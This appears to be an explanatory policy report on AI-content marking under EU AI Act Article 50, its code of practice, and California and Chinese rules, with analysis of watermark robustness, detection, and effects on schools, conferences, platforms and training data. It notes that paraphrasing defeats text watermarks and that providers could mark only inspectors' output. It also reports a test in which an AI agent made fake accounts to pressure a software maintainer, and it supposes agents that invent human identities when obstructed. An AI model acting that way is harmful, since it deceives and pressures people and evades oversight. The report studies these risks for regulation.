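Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who put AI systems on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video and to make this output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems). These requirements apply only as far as technically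 feasible, and providers can take cost into account.

The article also contains four duties to inform people directly:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Deployers must tell people when they use a system on them that recognizes emotions or sorts people into categories by biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.
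- Deployers must label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law was published nine days earlier, on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). For systems that were already on the market before August, the deadline for marking output was 2 December (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

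The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code, short strings of characters and messages that pass only between machines as output that needs no mark. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar, is also exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists translations, summaries and rewrites that change a text's style and meaning as changes that do need a mark. A student's own essay should therefore get a mark if a model translates it. The distinction isn't always clear, and Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines lists turning a photograph black and white under both the exempt changes and those that need a mark.

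National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The deployers' duties don't cover personal use, so a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it.

### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. As of September 2026, 95 organizations had signed its rules for providers. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or xAI. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but have to prove that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them individually.

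Under the code, files such as images, videos and PDFs need both a signed record and a watermark. Text in a chat window can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies can restrict access to the tools that read them, but they must give free access to regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions with a legitimate need. A company that replaces its tool must make sure the new one can read old marks, which would help a university check a thesis years later.

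The code sets no minimum detection rate, and signatories use their own tests to measure accuracy until recognized ones exist. Marks should survive ordinary changes, including paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, but only as far as is technically feasible. Current text watermarks probably won't survive much paraphrasing or translation. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing nearly wiped out an early watermark, and Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's textGrain drops to 17% after a quarter of the words change. To fine a company for a fragile watermark, a regulator would probably have to show that a sturdier one was feasible.

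Tools for recognizing unmarked content are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough. That judgment already looks out of date for ordinary English text. By November, the best detectors caught far more ordinary machine text than Nemecek and colleagues could identify using the open version of Google's watermark. The drafters' judgment is easier to defend for video and for text from brand-new models.

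Each company's watermark currently needs its own checker. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers have to upload an image to every company's tool by hand. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together. They can send a query to the relevant checkers automatically, build a shared checker, or add a publicly readable signpost that shows which company's tool to use.

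That choice affects the number of errors, because false positives add up when a text goes through many companies' checkers, while a signpost leads to a single test. But a signpost that everyone can read is easier for a cheat to find and remove. Companies could avoid some of the problem by sharing a watermark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners on transparency tools such as SynthID.

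### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, takes effect on the same date as the European rules but doesn't cover text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure into images, audio and video and offer a free tool that detects it. From January 2027, large platforms must check uploaded files for standard provenance data and show users what it contains. Websites that host models for download must not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures, so the law reaches open models in a way that the European code does not. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give buyers the option to embed a similar hidden record in what they capture.

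China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, do cover text. Services must attach visible labels to several kinds of content and put a hidden record into the file's metadata. Watermarks are optional. Platforms then have to sort what users post:

- If the file contains a hidden record, the platform labels the content as AI-generated.
- If it contains none but the user declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
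- If there is neither a record nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

The last of these grades requires a working detector for unmarked content, which neither the European nor the Californian law demands from platforms.

| Duty | What an inspector needs to check it |
|---|---|
| EU providers mark their output | Samples of the output and a tool that reads the mark |
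| EU providers reveal that a chatbot is an AI | A conversation with the chatbot |
| EU deployers label deepfakes and public-interest text | A surviving mark, or a detector for unmarked content |
| Californian platforms show provenance data | A test file with a known record |
| Chinese platforms label suspected AI content | A detector for unmarked content |

For public-interest text, even a perfect detector wouldn't settle whether a European publisher had broken the law, because an unlabeled news article written by a model is legal if an editor has properly reviewed it. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that publishers who have signed the code need documented workflows to claim this exemption, so an inspector would have to check those documents as well as the article.

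### Catching a provider that does not mark

A regulator can check whether a publicly available AI service marks its output by opening an ordinary account, generating some texts and running them through the provider's own checker. This doesn't require recognizing unmarked machine text.

An inspector can test whether a service watermarks its text even if the watermark is weak. Nemecek and colleagues could detect the open version of SynthID-Text in about 56% of 400-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, an inspector who generates 20 such texts should find the watermark in about 11. The checker would flag at most one of the 20 in only about one in 500,000 such tests if the service used the watermark, but in 98% of them if it didn't. The inspector should also submit some human texts, in case the checker flags everything.

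A provider could cheat by recognizing inspectors' accounts and marking only the output it sends to them. Inspectors can reduce that risk by using accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts. Signatories must give authorities their documentation and access to their marking tools on request.

Open-weight models are harder to oversee. According to Reed Smith, the final guidelines distinguish open-source AI systems, to which Article 50 applies, from open-source components such as models. A company that publishes only a model's weights may therefore have no duty to mark anything, although William Fry notes that the Commission encourages model makers to build marking in. Anyone who turns the weights into a public service becomes a provider. An inspector can test that service like any other, but can't test a copy on someone's own computer without knowing that it exists. Meta has signed the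 code, but people who download Muse-Glimmer can still run it with software that adds no watermark.

### What a missing mark would tell a reader

How much a reader can learn from a missing mark depends on how much machine text carries one. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For simplicity, count all of these pages as machine-written. If a check finds a share c of them and flags practically no human pages, the machine-written share among the pages that pass is

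0.24 × (1 − c) / (1 − 0.24 × c)

| Check | Machine-written share of the pages that pass |
|---|---|
| No check | 24% |
| Marks that a tool finds on 20% of machine pages | 20% |
| Marks that a tool finds on 50% of machine pages | 14% |
| Marks that a tool finds on 90% of machine pages | 3% |
| A detector that catches 97% of machine pages, marked or not | 0.9% |

Detection of unmarked content may last longer for some kinds of content than for others. In late 2026, for example, it still works on a long essay that AI wrote from a plain prompt, but not on a photograph from which AI has removed a parked car.

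### If unmarked machine text stays detectable

A reader who finds no mark could also run an ordinary detector, and negative results from both checks would be good evidence that a person wrote the text.

A regulator could search the web for unmarked machine text, but a single page would prove little, because the text may date from before August 2026, come from a private user or have lost its mark in editing. Thousands of unmarked pages from one writing service would justify an inspection.

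Tracing a text to its generator works worst for the companies that haven't signed the code. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the models that correctly named the lab behind nearly every text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so for at most 35% of texts from eight other labs. They usually attributed text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to GPT. A regulator who relied on style could therefore investigate Anthropic over text generated by Moonshot's model.

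Lasting detection would also have a downside, because models that recognize machine text can often identify anonymous human writers too. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, an AI conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. People who have published little are much harder to identify. Opus 5.5 couldn't name the author of any of 91 stories by writers it didn't know.

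Rewriting a text with AI hides its author only partially, according to Desai and colleagues. In Europe, it may also add a watermark. If a whistleblower used a chatbot to disguise a recognizable style, the watermark would let a newspaper's checker identify the text as AI-generated, which could make the accusation easier to dismiss.

### If only marked text can be identified

If detection failed, inspectors could still test whether public AI services mark their output, because they would generate the text themselves. They could no longer find people who run unmarked models, because they couldn't distinguish those models' text from human writing.

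The middle rows of the table would then describe what a reader can learn, but they overstate how much marks help against deception. They are based on the assumption that marks are equally common on all machine text, but someone who wants to deceive will look for a model that doesn't mark its output. Suppose that 90% of harmless machine text has a readable mark but only 10% of deceptive machine text does. Then 90% of deceptive texts and all human texts lack a mark, so a missing mark lowers the odds that a text is deceptive rather than human by only a tenth.

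Readers may not make that adjustment. If they get used to labels on AI content, they may trust unlabeled content more, including content from models that don't mark their output. Some publishers would also have a commercial reason to avoid marks. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it.

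### If neither can be identified

Marks could also fail, either because free rewriting tools remove them or because most people switch to models without them. Regulators might miss this because their inspections test text straight from the service. Every large provider could pass while hardly any machine text in circulation had a readable mark. To find out whether the law was working, a regulator would have to collect texts from people who agreed to disclose how they wrote them, and count how many marks had survived.

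If detection failed, a missing mark would not help a reader judge whether a machine wrote the text. A mark that was present would still be evidence that a model chose many of the words, unless someone had forged it. Duties that don't depend on examining content would remain, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Editors would still be responsible for what they publish, and fraud and defamation would still be illegal however the offender produced the text.

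### Conferences and journals

NeurIPS rejected 178 of about 967 submitted position papers after screening with the detector Pangram. If Pangram wrongly flags human-written position papers as rarely as it did the human-written abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, it probably flagged none, or at most about one. But those abstracts predate ChatGPT, so the test doesn't cover papers whose authors used AI only to improve their English.

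The conference probably missed more papers than it wrongly flagged. If Pangram missed three in ten of the machine-written papers, about 76 more reached the reviewers. Some of these may have gone undetected only because they were written with a newer model. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore recommend retesting detectors whenever a new model is released. They also mention that the journal PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. Journals have an advantage over conferences because they can usually wait for an author's explanation or a better detector.

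If only marked text were detectable, a conference could use watermark checkers instead, but it could enforce its ban only against authors who used a marked model and kept most of its wording. If neither kind of detection worked, the organizers could not enforce a ban by examining the papers. They could still limit how many papers each person submits, which would reduce reviewers' workload whether people or AI wrote the papers.

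### Schools

A detector's result is only one part of what a teacher knows about a student. The teacher has often seen the student's earlier work and can ask about the essay in person. If detection lasts, a flag can be a reason for that conversation, which helps protect students whose honest work the detector flags.

If marks are the only form of detection that lasts, schools will have access to the checkers, because the European code entitles educational institutions to it. The checkers would mostly catch students who don't know which models are unmarked. Students talk to each other, so that group would probably shrink quickly.

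If neither lasts, a school can't fairly grade essays written at home as though no one had used AI. It could allow AI and grade the result, or move the writing into supervised rooms. Supervision works for a two-hour essay, but not for a dissertation that takes months of reading and revision.

### Platforms facing influence campaigns

A platform can judge an account much more reliably from all its posts together than from a single post. But if a campaign uses a model fitted to human posts, as in the study by Dawkins and colleagues, the platform would need a classifier trained on output from that model or a similar one.

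Watermarks would help much less, because the European code requires them only for texts of at least 150 words, and most social media posts are shorter. People who run a campaign are also likely to choose a model that doesn't watermark its output.

Platforms have other evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of posts. Accounts in a campaign may share devices or internet addresses, have similar registration dates, or post the same links within minutes of each other. A platform can look for these signs whether people or models write the posts. These signs are also a better reason to remove an account than AI authorship, since many honest users have a chatbot polish what they post. Careful operators can vary their timing and equipment, but doing so for thousands of accounts costs money.

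### Developers filtering training data

Companies that train language models may want to remove machine text from their data, because a model that learns from too much of it can lose some of the variety of human writing. This is the easiest of the four uses because nobody loses a degree or a job when the filter discards a human page. A developer can therefore accept a false-positive rate of 5% or more to catch more machine text, and only has to make sure the filter doesn't discard most of the writing in some dialect or field.

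A filter as good as the one in the last row of the table would reduce the machine-written share of a web collection from 24% to 0.9%. Current filters would do worse on non-English text. At Pangram 4's detection rate of 71% for such text, about 8% of the remaining pages would be machine-written.

If only marked text is detectable, AI developers will need to run one another's checkers on billions of pages. The code allows companies to limit who uses a text checker, and it doesn't list AI developers among the experts who must get access. If no AI text is detectable, developers can keep using text from before 2022, which is almost entirely human-written but contains nothing about later events. For newer material, they would have to pay writers or rely on publishers they trust.

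### AI agents that pose as people

An AI agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, can deceive people without writing anything long. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

The European guidelines address this by requiring agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. Paul, Weiss notes that a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assist" isn't enough. Orrick adds that agents must make the disclosure at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorization. According to Reed Smith, developers must build the disclosure into the agent for any situation where it is reasonably likely to deal directly with a person.

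An inspector can test an ordinary commercial agent by giving it a task that involves writing to strangers and seeing how it introduces itself. This test would reveal an agent that never discloses that it is an AI, but it could easily miss one that discloses this in routine work and invents a human identity when someone obstructs it.

People who meet such an agent usually see only short messages, which are the hardest texts to judge and which the code doesn't require providers to watermark. Combining the messages would help if the provider marked them anyway. Suppose a simple watermark favors half of all tokens, and 60% of an agent's tokens are favored. A single message of 50 tokens has a z-score of 1.4, far too low to prove anything. Forty such messages contain 2,000 tokens and have a z-score of 8.9. The recipient of one message can't combine messages this way, but a platform that can see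 the whole account could if it had access to the checker.

If marks fail but unmarked text stays detectable, a platform can combine an account's messages and run an ordinary detector on them. Collecting enough messages takes time, and an agent can do its damage in the first few and then open a new account. If neither kind of detection works, the platform has to check the account holder instead of the text.

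### What could replace detection

Institutions that can't tell from a text who wrote it can ask for other evidence from the person who submits it.

For photographs, that evidence can come from the camera, which can sign each picture as it takes it. Anyone can later check that the file hasn't changed, although someone could still photograph an AI image on a screen. Writing has no comparable device. An author can sign an essay, but the signature shows only who vouches for it. That may be enough for a newspaper article or an expert report, because a named person then has to answer for a false claim. It doesn't work for people who need to stay anonymous, and if signatures became normal, readers might distrust anyone who didn't sign.

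Writers can also keep a record of how they worked. In the Caine Prize review, saved drafts supported Simbarashe Kundizeza's account. Dycke and colleagues showed that software can record the origin of every token as people write with a model's help. Such records are most convincing when the writer didn't expect to need them. If every student had to submit one, some would retype a chatbot's answer with pauses and corrections, and an agent could do the same automatically. Recording the screen or every keystroke makes faking harder, but it puts honest students under surveillance and doesn't suit people who draft on paper.

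A platform could require proof that each account belongs to a different person. An organization checks someone's passport or scans their face once, then issues a digital credential. With the right cryptography, the platform learns only that the holder passed the check. The holder could still use a model to write every post, but large numbers of fake accounts would become expensive. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, which a government could afford more easily than a small group of scammers. Someone without a passport could lose access to the platform, and everyone else would have to trust the organization with their documents or face scans.

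Testing whether an author understands the work doesn't require knowing who wrote the text. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that authors may use AI for the 2027 edition, but that each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. An author who can explain a proof and take responsibility for it is useful to readers even if a model found the proof.

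The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, so watching a ten-minute video for each would take about 278 hours. An author could also read a model's script aloud without understanding it. Live questions are harder to prepare for, but 20-minute oral exams for a course of 300 students would take 100 hours. Oral exams can also be unfair to students who are anxious or working in a second language, and teachers would have to allow for that when grading.
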